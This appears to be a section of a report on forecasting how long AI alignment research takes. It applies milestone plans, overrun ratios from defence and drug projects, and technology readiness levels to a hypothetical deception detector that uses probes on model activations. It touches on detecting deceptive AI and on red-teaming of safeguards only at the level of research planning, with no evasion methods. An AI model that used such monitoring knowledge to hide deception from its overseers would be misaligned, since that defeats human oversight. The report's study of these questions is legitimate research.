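UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, comes closest to working backwards from a success criterion. Its alignment team sketches safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough for a given use. The team looks for gaps in each argument and tries to turn them into well-defined subproblems that specialists in fields such as theoretical computer science can solve. One subproblem it lists is how the best way to make an AI reveal information interacts with debate, a proposed method for getting honest answers from AI systems.

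Pfau (2025) explains in *Scaling Alignment Research via Safety Cases* that dividing the work into subproblems lets people work on them in parallel and check the answers with proofs or experiments. The division also makes merge bias a serious concern. If a safety case needs ten independent subproblems solved, and each has a 90% chance of being solved within five years, the chance of solving all ten in that time is about 35%. The team could still repair the argument without solving every subproblem, so a forecaster should ask which ones have an alternative.

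Counting the subproblems is a poor way to estimate the remaining work. UK AISI says some areas have more detail mostly because its own teams and their collaborators have concentrated on them, so a closely studied area may have a longer list than one that is further from a solution. Such a list gives a forecaster part of the network, but experts would still have to supply durations and reaching probabilities.

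Anthropic (2026) does attach dates to goals in its Frontier Safety Roadmap. On 19 October 2026 the roadmap had five dated goals:

| Goal | Target date |
|---|---|
| Policy proposal on independent evaluators working inside AI companies | 15 December 2026 |
| Fully automated investigation of attacks that misuse its models | 1 January 2027 |
| Central, AI-analysed records of critical AI development work | 1 January 2027 |
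| Policy framework for the pace of AI development | 15 January 2027 |
| Broad improvements to security | 1 July 2027 |

None of these is an alignment research result. The roadmap did have an alignment goal, set for 1 October 2026, but Anthropic retired it in October while it considers which goals would be most effective. The goal covered checks on training data and tests of the models' behaviour against Claude's Constitution, the company's statement of how its models should behave. Anthropic found nothing in the data checks that its existing reviews had missed, so it stopped running the checks routinely. It still promises to keep the public version of the constitution up to date.

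Some of these goals make good milestones. Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026) includes a goal to build an internal method that would find ways past the company's safeguards as well as or better than everyone who had taken part in its public bounty scheme, a test that an outsider can understand. Anthropic stated "moderate confidence" in reaching this goal and warned that progress on a research problem is hard to predict. For the alignment goal, it had high confidence in most of the behavioural testing but only moderate confidence in the parts that relied on interpretability, the study of models' internal workings. Forecasters need numerical probabilities, because "moderate confidence" could mean 50% or 75%.

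The roadmap also shows that projects can delay each other by competing for resources, a dependency that PERT networks omit. Anthropic planned to finish a first study of extremely secure research environments by 15 May 2026, then moved the date to 30 September to put the resources into its broader security goal. Neither project needed the other's results. For a small research agenda, the scarce resource may be two or three people who are needed for every milestone. A simulation can include this limit by letting each person work on only one milestone at a time.

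*Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a commentary on the policy behind the roadmap, called the roadmap's first version "mostly very high level" but praised some of its details. Its dates are targets, chosen partly because Anthropic thinks its systems could plausibly automate the work of large, top-tier research teams as soon as early 2027. Anthropic expects to have met most of its goals by then. It still lists systematic alignment audits and other measures for upholding the constitution among the things it expects to have done, even though it has retired the goal that covered them.

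ARIA's plan had dates and dependencies. Safeguarded AI has a budget of £59 million and is due to end in 2027. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2025), a call for proposals from June of that year, set out this sequence:

| Date | Milestone |
|---|---|
| May 2026 | The machine-learning team approves the first requirements for the software |
| July 2026 | ARIA narrows the applications to between two and four areas |
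| September 2026 | Theory researchers hand the software teams a full specification of a language for models and proofs |
| August or September 2027 | The software teams finish, and the machine-learning organisation takes over the code |
| End of 2027 | Application teams deliver products or real pilot deployments |

The software teams had about a year to implement the specification. The application teams would then have about four months with the finished software, so a software delay of more than four months would leave them no time. Dalrymple had seen this risk, and his open questions included how each group could start sooner by working with a preliminary version of whatever it depended on.

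Under the plan, ARIA would also review each software team after 12 months and close the project if it saw no viable way forward. A forecaster could have treated passing this review as a milestone, asked experts for the probability that each team would reach it, and later compared their answers with the results.

ARIA's dated milestones covered only the programme and stopped at the end of 2027, so they could support an estimate of when the demonstrations would be ready but not of when the larger goal would be met. In a diagram for an argument about international cooperation, Dalrymple put the research needed after a successful programme at 10 years, compared with a perceived 30 years at the time.

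### When the milestones are replaced

Five months after publishing this sequence, ARIA abandoned part of it. ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) explains that general AI models had improved faster than Dalrymple expected. He now thought many of the capabilities the machine-learning team was meant to develop would soon arrive anyway, so a dedicated team seemed much less valuable to him than it had at the start. He also thought it more likely than not that ARIA would select none of the applicants. ARIA's leaders agreed to cancel the competition.

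ARIA moved the £18 million for machine learning into software tools and theory, according to Ammann's *Safeguarded AI*, the revised thesis of May 2026. ARIA also dropped a planned call for applications in physical systems and shifted the programme's focus to cybersecurity, according to the programme's main page, also titled *Safeguarded AI*. In August 2026 the page still listed the machine-learning area as cancelled.

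So two of the five milestones in the June 2025 sequence had named a team that would never exist. A PERT analysis would have been useless for these two, however good its duration estimates were. The reason for the change was encouraging, since ARIA expected general AI progress to do part of the work. For each milestone, a forecaster should also estimate how likely it is that someone outside the agenda will supply the result or make it unnecessary.

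ARIA also changed its aim. The original aim included building agreement that powerful AI should be deployed only behind safeguards with mathematical guarantees. Ammann writes that timely international consensus on this has become less likely, so the programme now concentrates on making society more resilient. She also plans to keep revising what counts as an ambitious application as AI improves. Revising goals like this is sensible management, but it means a programme could succeed without ever meeting the criterion in someone's forecast. Forecasters should keep their original criterion and make a separate forecast for the new one.

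Google DeepMind's interpretability team replaced its milestones for the opposite reason. It had worked on sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activations into many features, ideally ones people can understand. The field had measurable milestones, such as describing the activations more accurately with fewer active features, and in 2024 the team released a large collection of sparse autoencoders for Google's Gemma 2 models. The team then tested whether the features helped detect harmful intent in users' requests, including kinds of requests that weren't in the training data, but ordinary probes did better. In March 2025 the team announced that it was deprioritizing sparse autoencoder research.

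By December 2025 the team had described a broader change of direction. It would work less on fully reverse-engineering models and more on problems that bear directly on safety, and it would check its progress using tasks with measurable results. The team had been reaching its earlier milestones, so a plan based on them would have seemed on track until someone tested the features on a practical task.

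If Agenda A's plan had included the milestone "explain most of a model's activations", reaching it could likewise have raised the estimated chance of success without bringing a detector much closer. A safer milestone is an easier version of the success criterion, such as catching 90% of deceptive transcripts from one unfamiliar model with a false-alarm rate of 1%. DeepMind's result also shows why a forecaster shouldn't treat the end of one approach as the end of the agenda, since the probes that did better are still available for detecting deception.

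A milestone plan is less useful for predicting later years because researchers may replace its milestones before reaching them. If there is a 20% chance each year that researchers will abandon the plan's remaining milestones, only 11% of plans will last ten years. The 20% is invented, but ARIA's sequence of milestones lasted less than six months. For Agenda A, the figures for the agreed transcripts are therefore more reliable than those for the outside test, which wouldn't begin for another six and a half years under this plan.

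## Correcting for overruns

Agenda A's own researchers supplied the durations in its milestone plan, and people usually underestimate how long their own work will take. Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky named this tendency the planning fallacy in 1979. *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"* (Buehler, Griffin and Ross, 1994) describes people as confident that their own project will go to plan even though they know that most similar projects have run late.

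Kahneman and Tversky attribute overruns to planners concentrating on the task in front of them and neglecting how long similar tasks have taken. Planners imagine the steps that lead to the finish, but few of the possible interruptions. Buehler and colleagues add that people who do remember earlier delays tend to blame them on one-off causes. For example, an academic who got no work done last weekend because the in-laws were visiting expects to do better this weekend, when they are away.

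To measure the effect, Buehler and colleagues asked 37 psychology students in the last semester of a thesis course to predict when they would hand in their theses.

| Question | Average answer | Share who finished by their own date |
|---|---|---|
| If everything went as well as it possibly could | 27.4 days | 10.8% |
| Best estimate | 33.9 days | 29.7% |
| If everything went as poorly as it possibly could | 48.6 days | 48.7% |

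"Exploring the 'Planning Fallacy'" (Buehler, Griffin and Ross, 1994) compared students' predictions of when they would finish their theses with when they did. The students took 55.5 days on average, about 1.6 times their best estimate, and over half missed even their worst-case date. The high durations in Agenda A's plan may therefore be too low as well.

The estimates were still useful, because students who predicted later dates tended to finish later, with a correlation of 0.77 between predicted and actual times. This is a reason to correct a plan rather than discard it. Asking for the worst case made the predictions less optimistic but no more accurate, with an average error of about 23 days in both cases. In a later experiment, students told to connect relevant past experiences with their predictions showed no optimistic bias.

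### Reference class forecasting

Reference class forecasting does the same thing with data from many projects. *Planning for the planning fallacy* traces the method to Kahneman and Dan Lovallo, and describes a simpler version in which Bent Flyvbjerg and others compared the predicted and actual costs of a large sample of projects. Applied to time, it has four steps:

1. Choose past projects that resemble the present one in ambition and in how far they had got when someone made the plan.
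2. Divide each project's actual time by its planned time.
3. Put these ratios in order.
4. Decide how much confidence you want, find the ratio that this share of projects stayed within, and multiply the new plan by it.

*Predictability of the Costs, Time, and Success of Development* (Marshall and Meckling, 1962), a RAND Corporation paper, compared early predictions of when ten weapon systems would enter service with the dates when they did. The ratios of actual to predicted time were 1.1, 1.2, 1.2, 1.3, 1.5, 1.5, 1.5, 1.6, 2.0 and 2.5. Based on these ratios, one would multiply the length of a new plan by 1.5 for an even chance of finishing on time, by 1.6 for 80% confidence and by 2.0 for 90%. An eight-year plan would become 12, 13 or 16 years. With only ten cases, the 90% figure depends on a single weapon system.

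As a shortcut, the forum post *Planning Fallacy* recommends asking an experienced outsider how long similar projects have taken and ignoring whatever seems special about this one. It says this works only if the project is broadly similar to past ones. Nobody has finished a deception detector that meets Agenda A's criterion, so an outsider has no durations to report. Overrun ratios are easier to borrow from another field, because the fields need only be similar in how badly people plan.

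### Overruns in research and development

Marshall and Meckling found an average delay of two years. When they could choose between dates, they picked those that made the error look small, and none of the ten programmes was delayed by spending below the original plan. Contractors wanted their proposals accepted and faced little penalty for optimism, so some of the error may have been salesmanship. The students had no contract to win, which suggests that people are too optimistic even without that incentive. An estimate in a grant application may be too short for both reasons.

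More ambitious projects also overran their estimates by more. Technical experts sorted 22 weapon programmes by the size of the advance each involved. Production costs were about 1.3 times the early estimates for small advances and between 3.4 and 5 times for large ones, depending on who adjusted the figures. Marshall and Meckling report the same tendency for development time, but don't give a breakdown.

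*System Acquisition Strategies* (Perry, Smith and colleagues, 1971) found that weapon schedules slipped by only about 15% on average in the 1960s. The improvement over the 1950s seems to have come from choosing easier projects. On a 20-point scale of technical advance, programmes averaged 12.2 in the 1950s and 8.9 in the 1960s. For programmes of similar length and difficulty, cost overruns did not differ significantly between the two decades.

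Later studies have larger samples. *A Systems Estimation Approach to Cost, Schedule, and Quantity Outcomes* (Williamson, 2014) has schedule data for 108 major US defence programmes. About 60% were late, 32% were on time and 8% were early. The average overrun was 18%, but the median was only 8%, because a few programmes were extremely late.

*Schedule and Cost Estimations Through the Decades* (Jones, White and colleagues, 2023) covers 120 such programmes that began full development between the 1970s and the 2010s. It measures delay as a share of the time a programme actually took, so the median slip of 21% for the 2000s means a typical programme took 1.27 times as long as planned. The study found no statistically significant improvement over the five decades. The 2010s look best, with a median slip of 8%, but many of those programmes were still running and could slip further.

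Drug development is closer to research. *How Common Is Cost Overrun and Cost Growth?* summarises work by Edwin Mansfield's team on two American pharmaceutical companies between 1950 and 1967. At one, new dosage forms of existing drugs took 33% longer than planned and new chemical entities took 89% longer. At the other, new products took more than three times as long as planned. The two firms' data are not strictly comparable, but a gap this wide suggests that an organisation should use its own records if it has any. The same chapter reports that 91 projects at Swedish engineering companies overran by 60% on average.

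| Sample | Actual time divided by planned time | Spread |
|---|---|---|
| 10 US weapon systems (Marshall and Meckling) | Mean 1.5 | 1.1 to 2.5 |
| 108 US defence programmes (Williamson) | Mean 1.18, median 1.08 | Standard deviation 0.29, maximum 2.5 |
| 120 US defence programmes (Jones and colleagues) | Median between 1.09 and 1.32, depending on the decade | Standard deviation of the slip between 15 and 50 percentage points |
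| 75 projects at the first drug company | Mean 1.61 | Averages from 1.33 to 1.89 by type of project |
| 69 projects at the second drug company | Mean 2.95 | Averages from 2.64 to 3.24 by type of project |

A forecaster who knows only how far past projects went over budget can't say much about how late they were. According to Williamson, Merton Peck and Frederic Scherer's study of weapons programmes, also from 1962, found a correlation of 0.57 between cost overruns and delays. A 1990 study that Williamson quotes found no relationship.

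Summary figures for overruns can mislead, as recent audits of NASA's large projects show. GAO's *NASA Assessments of Major Projects* (2024) reports that the portfolio's total delay fell from 20.9 years to 14.5 years in one year, mainly because two projects, each four years late, left the portfolio after demonstrating their initial capability. Excluding those two, the total rose by 1.6 years. GAO's *NASA* (2026) found new delays at only two of 18 projects in development, adding up to two months. But that counts only one year's slippage, and a project can be on time against a schedule that its managers have already extended. Overruns are also concentrated in a few projects. In GAO's *NASA* (2025), three of 53 projects account for almost half of all cost overruns since 2009. A forecaster therefore needs the whole distribution of ratios, because the median can be low even when the worst overruns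 are very large.

### Projects that never finish

An abandoned project has no finishing date, so nobody can calculate its ratio, and most studies leave it out. Jones and colleagues excluded 26 terminated programmes. Buehler and colleagues calculated their average of 55.5 days without four students who still hadn't handed in a thesis two semesters after the survey. If those four had finished after eight months, including them would have raised the average to about 75 days.

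*How Common Is Cost Overrun and Cost Growth?* points out that builders seldom leave a bridge unfinished, whereas firms often drop software and R&D projects that miss their targets. A project far behind schedule is presumably more likely to lose its funding, so the projects that finish are probably the more punctual ones.

One way to include abandoned projects is to count them as taking forever. If two cancelled programmes were added to Marshall and Meckling's ten, the multiplier for 80% confidence would rise from 1.6 to 2.5, and no multiplier would give 90% confidence, because only ten of the 12 projects finished. Agenda A's plan already includes a separate 28% chance that its researchers reach every milestone, so its durations should use ratios from finished projects only, to avoid counting abandonment twice.

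The records also start late in a project's life. Marshall and Meckling deliberately left out basic research and the first testing of new ideas, and studied the later stage, when engineers turn tested components into usable equipment. Jones and colleagues start from a similar point. Agenda A still lacks agreed examples of deception, so its planners know less than the weapon designers did when they made their estimates.

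### The corrected plan for Agenda A

Under the milestone plan, Agenda A takes 8.0 years on average if its researchers can reach every milestone. Multiplying every duration by 1.5 raises the mean to 12 years and the standard deviation from two years to three. The chance of finishing within ten years falls from 84% to 25%. Multiplying by the 28% chance of reaching all the milestones gives a 7% chance of success by the end of 2036, down from 24%.

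| Source of the factor | Factor | Mean time if every milestone is reachable | Chance of success by the end of 2036 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 1 | 8.0 years | 24% |
| Weapons of the 1960s, average | 1.15 | 9.2 years | 18% |
| Defence programmes begun in the 2000s, median | 1.27 | 10.1 years | 13% |
| Weapons of the 1950s, average | 1.5 | 12.0 years | 7% |
| New chemical entities at the first drug company | 1.89 | 15.1 years | 2% |
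| New products at the second drug company | 3.24 | 25.9 years | Under 1% |

Agenda A seeks something that has never existed, which makes it more like a new chemical entity than a routine weapon. That favors an estimate of 2% over 13%, but there are reasons to think such a large factor overcorrects.

The correction factor has to multiply the same kind of estimate that it came from. Marshall and Meckling's ratios compare actual dates with the dates people had predicted. Agenda A's researchers, asked for a single date, might well have added up their likely durations and said six years. PERT's mean of eight years already adds two years for possible delays. Multiplying the six-year estimate by 1.5 gives nine years, rather than the 12 we would get from PERT's mean. With the six-year figure, eight of the ten weapon ratios give a finish within ten years, and the chance of success by 2036 is 22%.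 With the eight-year figure, only three do, and the chance is 8%. Before doing any arithmetic on the plan, a forecaster should therefore record what date the team would have announced.

Past overruns already include rework and forgotten steps. In the previous section, allowing for failed outside tests raised Agenda A's mean from 8.0 to 10.4 years, a factor of 1.3. Multiplying 10.4 by another 1.5 would count the same delays twice. One can either itemise the likely delays or use a factor from past projects, and comparing the two totals is a useful check.

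Some weapon programmes also ran late because the military asked for more after development had begun. Perry and colleagues attribute about half of the cost growth, and part of the delay, to such changes. Agenda A's criterion stays fixed in the forecast, which removes this source of delay but also means the team can't finish on time by settling for a 95% detection rate.

### Dated aims in alignment

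OpenAI set the best-known timeline in alignment in July 2023, when it created a Superalignment team under Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike to solve the core technical challenges of aligning superintelligence within four years. It promised the team a fifth of the computing power it had secured so far. OpenAI called the goal very ambitious and did not guarantee success, so July 2027 was a target rather than a forecast.

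Sutskever and Leike left in May 2024, and OpenAI disbanded the team after ten months. Leike said the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. Multiplying its four-year goal by 1.5 would have moved the date to July 2029, and the second drug company's factor for new products would have moved it to 2036. Both dates assume that the team keeps working until it succeeds, so neither accounts for the chance that OpenAI would disband it, which mattered more for this goal than any multiplier.

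On the day that OpenAI announced the team, NMorrison (2023) opened a question on the forecasting site Metaculus about whether OpenAI will say, by the end of June 2027, that it has met the same goal. The forecast was 1% in September 2025 and still 1% in June 2026, with 218 forecasters. OpenAI could make that announcement without having solved the problem, or fail to make it after solving it, but 1% is so low that these distinctions hardly matter.

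On a related Metaculus question, forecasters are estimating what percentage of alignment experts in a 2029 survey will consider the techniques of the time sufficient. Their estimate fell from 40.6% in September 2025 to 19.8% in June 2026. Fewer than 40 people had forecast on it, so the fall may reflect a few people changing their minds.

In an April 2025 essay, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company's goal was for interpretability to reliably detect most problems in models by 2027. He also said he would bet strongly on interpretability becoming a reliable way to diagnose problems, even in very advanced AI, within five to ten years. That forecast means 2030 to 2035, two to six times as far away as the target, though part of the gap arises because the forecast is for a somewhat harder task. The 2027 date is therefore a goal, not Anthropic's estimate of when interpretability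 will work.

There is still time to meet the target, but it is hard to see how an outsider would check it, because there is no agreed list of problems to measure "most problems" against. None of the dated goals on Anthropic's roadmap in October 2026 were about interpretability, because the company had just retired the alignment goal that partly relied on it.

Targets can still affect when people finish. In a classroom survey by Buehler and colleagues, students said they finished about three-quarters of their projects on the day of the deadline. But a student can meet a deadline by handing in a mediocre thesis, whereas a detector that misses too many lies has not met its criterion. Weapon developers faced similarly firm requirements, and Marshall and Meckling found that they usually finished late or went over budget before they accepted lower performance.

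### Can the correction have the wrong sign?

Every ratio in the tables above is greater than one. In AI, however, several capabilities have arrived sooner than experts forecast. ARIA cancelled part of Safeguarded AI because general models had improved faster than Dalrymple expected. If research tools improve that quickly, multiplying a plan's estimated duration by 1.5 might make the estimate less accurate.

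Part of this conflict comes from who made the forecast. The planning fallacy concerns people's predictions about their own work. In the final experiment by Buehler and colleagues, observers overestimated how long someone else would take to finish a task. Experts who underestimate another laboratory's progress may therefore still be too optimistic about their own. Capability results that arrive earlier than forecast are weak evidence that alignment teams will meet their own dates.

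The other part is a real change in how fast people can work. None of the projects in these records had tools that improved as quickly as AI has. Agenda A's baseline conditions exclude any speed-up from AI, so the correction still applies under them. A forecaster who drops those conditions should estimate the speed-up separately, because an overrun factor and an AI factor can cancel out and hide how uncertain both are. Suppose there is a 30% chance that AI speeds up the work enough to finish any reachable plan by 2036, and that otherwise the ten weapon ratios apply to the eight-year mean. The chance of finishing in time is then $0.3+0.7\times0.3$, or 51%, and the chance of success is 14%, compared with 8% using the weapon ratios alone and 24% with no correction.

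A multiplier also can't fix a plan that has the wrong milestones, such as the two in ARIA's sequence that depended on a team it never created. Lengthening Agenda A's schedule doesn't change its 72% chance of never reaching every milestone. If probes turn out to be a dead end, the detector's four-year duration is irrelevant, even multiplied by 1.5.

The forecaster will get the first ratio of actual to planned time for Agenda A when its researchers finish the agreed transcripts. The plan allows an average of 2.5 years for this. If it takes four years, the ratio is 1.6, and the forecaster can start to replace evidence about missile and drug projects with evidence about this team. One ratio should get little weight against dozens of past projects, but the team can collect more quickly by writing down a predicted completion date for every experiment and dataset.

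## Timing the stages with technology readiness levels

If past projects' progress has been recorded on a common scale, a forecaster can also take durations directly from those projects, without starting from a plan and correcting it. The usual scale is technology readiness levels. A NASA researcher devised it in 1974 with seven levels, and it now has nine. Each level corresponds to a demonstration, and the right-hand column below gives a rough equivalent for a deception detector.

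| Level | What NASA asks for | A deception detector at that level |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Scientists observe and report the basic principles | Researchers find that a model's activations carry information about truth |
| 2 | Someone formulates a concept or application | Someone proposes using those activations to catch deception |
| 3 | Analysis and experiment prove the critical function | A probe separates planted lies from honest answers |
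| 4 | A component works in the laboratory | The detector works on agreed transcripts from a small model |
| 5 | A component works in a relevant environment | It works on a model like those in use, doing realistic tasks |
| 6 | A prototype system works in a relevant environment | The complete tool, with its thresholds and software, works on such a model |
| 7 | A prototype works in space | The tool works inside a developer's live service |
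| 8 | The finished system passes its qualification tests | Outside testers confirm its error rates on unfamiliar models |
| 9 | The system succeeds on real missions | Developers rely on it, and it catches real deception |

GAO's *Technology Readiness Assessment Guide* (2020) recommends starting with a system's critical technologies, the new or newly applied parts it needs to meet its requirements. Assessors then assign each one a readiness level based on the most demanding test it has passed. Higher levels require testing something closer to the final product, in a more realistic setting.

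Agenda A's two critical technologies are a trusted way to label transcripts and the detector itself. The agenda is at level 3 because probes can already separate planted lies from honest answers, which is a proof of concept. Level 4 requires a laboratory test that experts accept, and Smith and colleagues' objections about labelling prevent that. The agenda's success criterion is closest to level 8, because a finished tool must pass an outside test but nobody has to use it afterwards.

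### Four assumptions

How much a forecaster can do with these levels depends on what they are willing to assume. El-Khoury and Kenley (2014), in *An Assumptions-Based Framework for TRL-Based Cost and Schedule Models*, distinguish four assumptions, from weakest to strongest:

1. **Levels come in order.** Every technology passes through all of them, in the same sequence. If so, a project at level 6 has fewer risky steps left than it had at level 2, but the forecaster can't say how long they will take.
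2. **Each step has its own distribution of durations.** This lets the forecaster use past times for a step to predict the next project's time for the same step.
3. **The steps within one technology are related.** A forecaster can then adjust the estimate if a technology has been unusually fast or slow so far.
4. **The number measures maturity and risk.** This is what people assume when they average the levels of several components, or fit a line relating delay to level.

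Some of the evidence for separate distributions comes from El-Khoury and Kenley, who had data on 582 technologies that the US Army commissioned between 2005 and 2009. In eight statistical comparisons, the times for different steps were clearly distinguishable. But the dates were promises from project briefings, so El-Khoury had to add random variation based on how other defence projects had turned out. A forecast that uses the Army's durations should also include an overrun factor like those in the previous section.

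The assumption that the number measures risk has the weakest support. Levels are ranks, so the step from 2 to 3 may not be as big as the step from 7 to 8. In several published regressions, level seemed to explain 90% or more of the variation in cost or schedule, but the figures were lower when Edmund Conrow, a risk management specialist, reanalysed two of the datasets. In one, level explained only 26% of the variation in schedule changes. In the other, after adjusting for the small number of data points, it explained 52% of the variation in one regression and 2% in another.

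Conrow also tried to correct the scale by asking experts to compare the maturity of every pair of levels. On his adjusted scale, level 3 scores 0.7, level 6 scores 2.9 and level 9 scores 9.1. A technology at level 3 is therefore less than a tenth of the way up the adjusted scale, although it is a third of the way up the original. El-Khoury and Kenley object that "maturity" is too vague for experts to compare. They suggest asking about something more definite, such as the odds of meeting a schedule when starting from each level.

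A forecast of dates doesn't need this last assumption, because it can use the recorded times without doing arithmetic on the levels.

### How long the steps have taken

The best-known records cover 19 aeronautical technologies at NASA, from runway grooves to a system for removing ice from wings. Researchers interviewed NASA staff about when each technology reached each level. The staff couldn't always remember, so the researchers smoothed some of the dates. All 19 reached level 6, and 12 reached level 9. The records leave out technologies that NASA abandoned on the way, so they can show how long success takes but not how often it happens.

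El-Khoury and Kenley calculated that the standard deviation of the time remaining until level 9 exceeds ten years for technologies at level 5 or below and drops to 5.6 years at level 6. They treat this as support for GAO's advice to bring a technology to level 7 before starting full engineering development.

Nearly all of that drop comes from one technology, the tiltrotor, which lets an aircraft take off like a helicopter and fly like an aeroplane. It took 22 years to get from level 5 to level 6. Without it, the standard deviation is 4.6 years at level 5 and 4.4 years at level 6. The advice may still be good, but the NASA data are weak evidence for a threshold there and better evidence that one step can occasionally take decades.

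Technologies that move quickly through one early step tend to move quickly through the next. The correlation between the times (on a logarithmic scale) for going from level 2 to 3 and from 3 to 4 is 0.91. The correlation between the times for going from 3 to 4 and from 6 to 7 is only 0.11, possibly because a technology often moves from a research laboratory to a development team around level 6, so different people are doing different work.

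El-Khoury compared several ways of using a technology's own history to predict its later steps. The best reduced an overall measure of forecast error by 15% relative to always predicting the median. The gain is modest, and the method may have fitted quirks of a very small dataset, so El-Khoury and Kenley suggest using medians until someone tests the method on more cases.

Aeronautics may also be a poor guide to other fields. Crépin, El-Khoury and Kenley (2012), in *It's All Rocket Science*, compared the NASA times with those of about 25 technologies that the US Department of Energy developed to stabilise nuclear materials, and found them very similar. But the department had used a different maturity scale. The researchers tried 33 ways of converting it into readiness levels and chose among them partly by how well the results matched NASA's, so a good match was likely. They also compared only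 the steps from 5 to 7 and from 6 to 7, which come late in development, so the comparison is almost no help for Agenda A's next steps.

Results from a larger NASA database are less orderly. Alexander (2018), in *Parametric Cost and Schedule Modeling for Early Technology Development*, analysed 395 projects with known durations and known starting and ending levels.

| Levels at start and end | Projects | Median duration |
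|---|---|---|
| 3 to 4 | 66 | 35.5 months |
| 4 to 5 | 17 | 30 months |
| 5 to 6 | 19 | 36 months |
| 3 to 5 | 24 | 35 months |
| 3 to 6 | 33 | 59 months |

Projects that started at level 3 and gained two levels took no longer than those that gained one. Across the whole database, the correlation between levels gained and duration was only 0.32, and Alexander gave up trying to predict duration from levels gained. Many of the median durations were close to three years, which suggests that projects often last as long as their funding does, whatever progress they make.

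Adding up the median times for single steps can overestimate how long the whole distance takes. The medians for going from level 3 to 4, 4 to 5 and 5 to 6 add up to eight and a half years, but projects that went all the way from 3 to 6 took about five. A forecaster should use projects that covered the whole distance where there are enough of them.

### Estimating Agenda A

El-Khoury and Kenley recommend a method called the bootstrap, which draws repeatedly from the past cases to find out how much an estimate depends on which cases happened to be in the sample. Applied to an agenda, the procedure is:

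1. Place the technology on the scale and decide which level counts as success.
2. Find past technologies that went through all the steps in between, and add up how long each one took.
3. Draw a new set of the same size at random from these totals, allowing repeats, and record its median.
4. Do this thousands of times. The middle 95% of the medians gives an interval for the typical time.
5. To get the chance of success by a date, count the share of the original totals that fall within it.

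Some forecasters draw each step separately, which would let a very slow early step come from one technology and a very fast one from another. Keeping each technology's history together preserves the correlations between its steps. Doing this for the 19 NASA technologies, starting from level 3, gives:

| Level that counts as success | Technologies | Median | Range | Share within ten years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
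| 6 | 19 | 4 years | 0.6 to 24 years | 89% |
| 7 | 12 | 6 years | 1 to 32 years | 83% |
| 8 | 12 | 9 years | 2.2 to 32 years | 67% |
| 9 | 12 | 12 years | 2.3 to 43 years | 42% |

If level 8 counts as success, Agenda A therefore has a 67% chance of succeeding by the end of 2036, assuming that it succeeds eventually and behaves like these technologies. Choosing a different level can change this estimate by 25 percentage points or more, and reasonable people could disagree about which level the outside test corresponds to.

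The median of nine years is also uncertain. A simpler method, ranking the 12 totals and taking the third and tenth, gives a 95% interval of 6 to 16 years. That interval is for the typical technology, so it would be a mistake to report it as the range for Agenda A. A thirteenth technology from the same source would have about an 85% chance of taking between 2.2 and 32 years, the shortest and longest times on record.

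Agenda A's history suggests a lower chance of success. It has taken ten years to reach level 3, longer than any of the 19 NASA technologies, whose median was two years. If we take the 12 technologies with complete records and keep only the six that were slowest to reach level 3 (all still faster than Agenda A), the median time to level 8 rises to 11.5 years and the chance of success within ten years falls to 50%.

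The early years may be less informative than this suggests. Metcalf, Schendt and Vera (2022), in *Using Technology Readiness Levels to Predict the Future of Nuclear Weapons*, call levels 1 and 2 symbolic and doubt that the time spent reaching level 3 is a meaningful measure of progress. A component can pass through these levels quickly if someone has already used the technology elsewhere. Dubos and Saleh, in *Spacecraft Technology Portfolio*, leave levels 1 to 3 out of their schedule model because those levels usually belong to early research. By their standard, it is too early to forecast Agenda A this way.

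### When several technologies must be ready

Most systems need more than one new technology and can't be finished until the slowest one is ready. Dubos and Saleh simulate a spacecraft's schedule by drawing a development time for each instrument, taking the longest, and adding time for integration and shipping. In records from 21 NASA spacecraft, the fitted average integration time rose from about nine months with one instrument to 32 months with six.

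If the labelling method and the detector were independent and could be developed side by side, each with a 67% chance of reaching level 8 in time, the chance of both reaching it would be 44%. Averaging the two levels would hide this merge bias, since an average of 5 could mean two parts at level 5 or one at level 8 and one at level 2.

Metcalf and colleagues built a similar simulation from the histories of about 400 components of American nuclear weapons. A weapon can't enter production until every component reaches level 8, so the schedule tends to depend on the slowest 5% to 20% of components. Their records come mainly from two programmes near completion and one about halfway through, so the components that have already reached level 7 or 8 are likely to be the easier ones. Metcalf and colleagues acknowledge that this makes their estimates too short.

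They also found that readiness scores can stop reflecting actual readiness. The weapons programmes use a separate scale for manufacturing, and components with high scores kept having production problems. Production sites had often tied the scores to the programme's milestones, whether or not anyone could make the component reliably. The same could happen to Agenda A if its funders expected it to reach a new level every two years.

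### Where alignment research doesn't fit

NASA and the Department of Defense have published versions of the scale for software. In 2022 Alexander Lavin and colleagues proposed one for machine learning that runs from level 0 to level 9. These scales help a team decide what evidence to ask for at each stage, but a forecaster also needs a record of how long the stages take. Alignment techniques don't seem to have a standard scale or such a record, so assigning a technique to a level is a matter of judgment.

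A readiness level applies to a particular use of a technique. Training a model on people's ratings of its answers is at level 9 for making a chatbot helpful, because developers have used it in commercial chatbots for years. The same technique might be at level 2 or 3 for controlling a model whose work people can't reliably judge, and its commercial record would not raise that level.

Probes for knowing falsehoods are probably at level 4, since Hollinsworth and colleagues got good results in a laboratory test. The *AgentDecept* probe was tested on AI agents carrying out tasks, which is closer to the "relevant environment" of level 5. But it missed most deceptive runs at a strict false-alarm rate, so whether it has reached level 5 depends on how well a probe must perform to count as working. The level definitions leave that threshold to the system's requirements, so two teams could report the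 same level for tools that miss very different numbers of lies.

Debate, which UK AISI studies partly through proofs, is even harder to place on the scale, because a theorem has no prototype to test in a laboratory and then in space. Mathematicians could prove everything a debate method requires while the technique stayed at level 2 or 3. If engineers then built it within a year, a forecast based on levels would have missed nearly all the progress that made it possible.

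A more general difficulty is that the relevant environment keeps changing. Space instruments face much the same conditions from year to year, but a deception detector has to work on new models, which may represent beliefs differently or be better at hiding them. Each new generation of models could make a previously realistic test outdated.

A technique can therefore drop back a level, which breaks even the weakest of the four assumptions. Metcalf and colleagues record the same thing happening with hardware when a component fails to work as expected, or when a programme discovers that an older technology doesn't meet its new requirements. Lavin's scale for machine-learning projects also allows a review to send a project back to an earlier stage.

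Sparse autoencoders may be an example from alignment. In 2024 a forecaster might have put them at level 4 as a tool for detecting harmful intent. After ordinary probes outperformed them at this task, even level 3 would have seemed too high.

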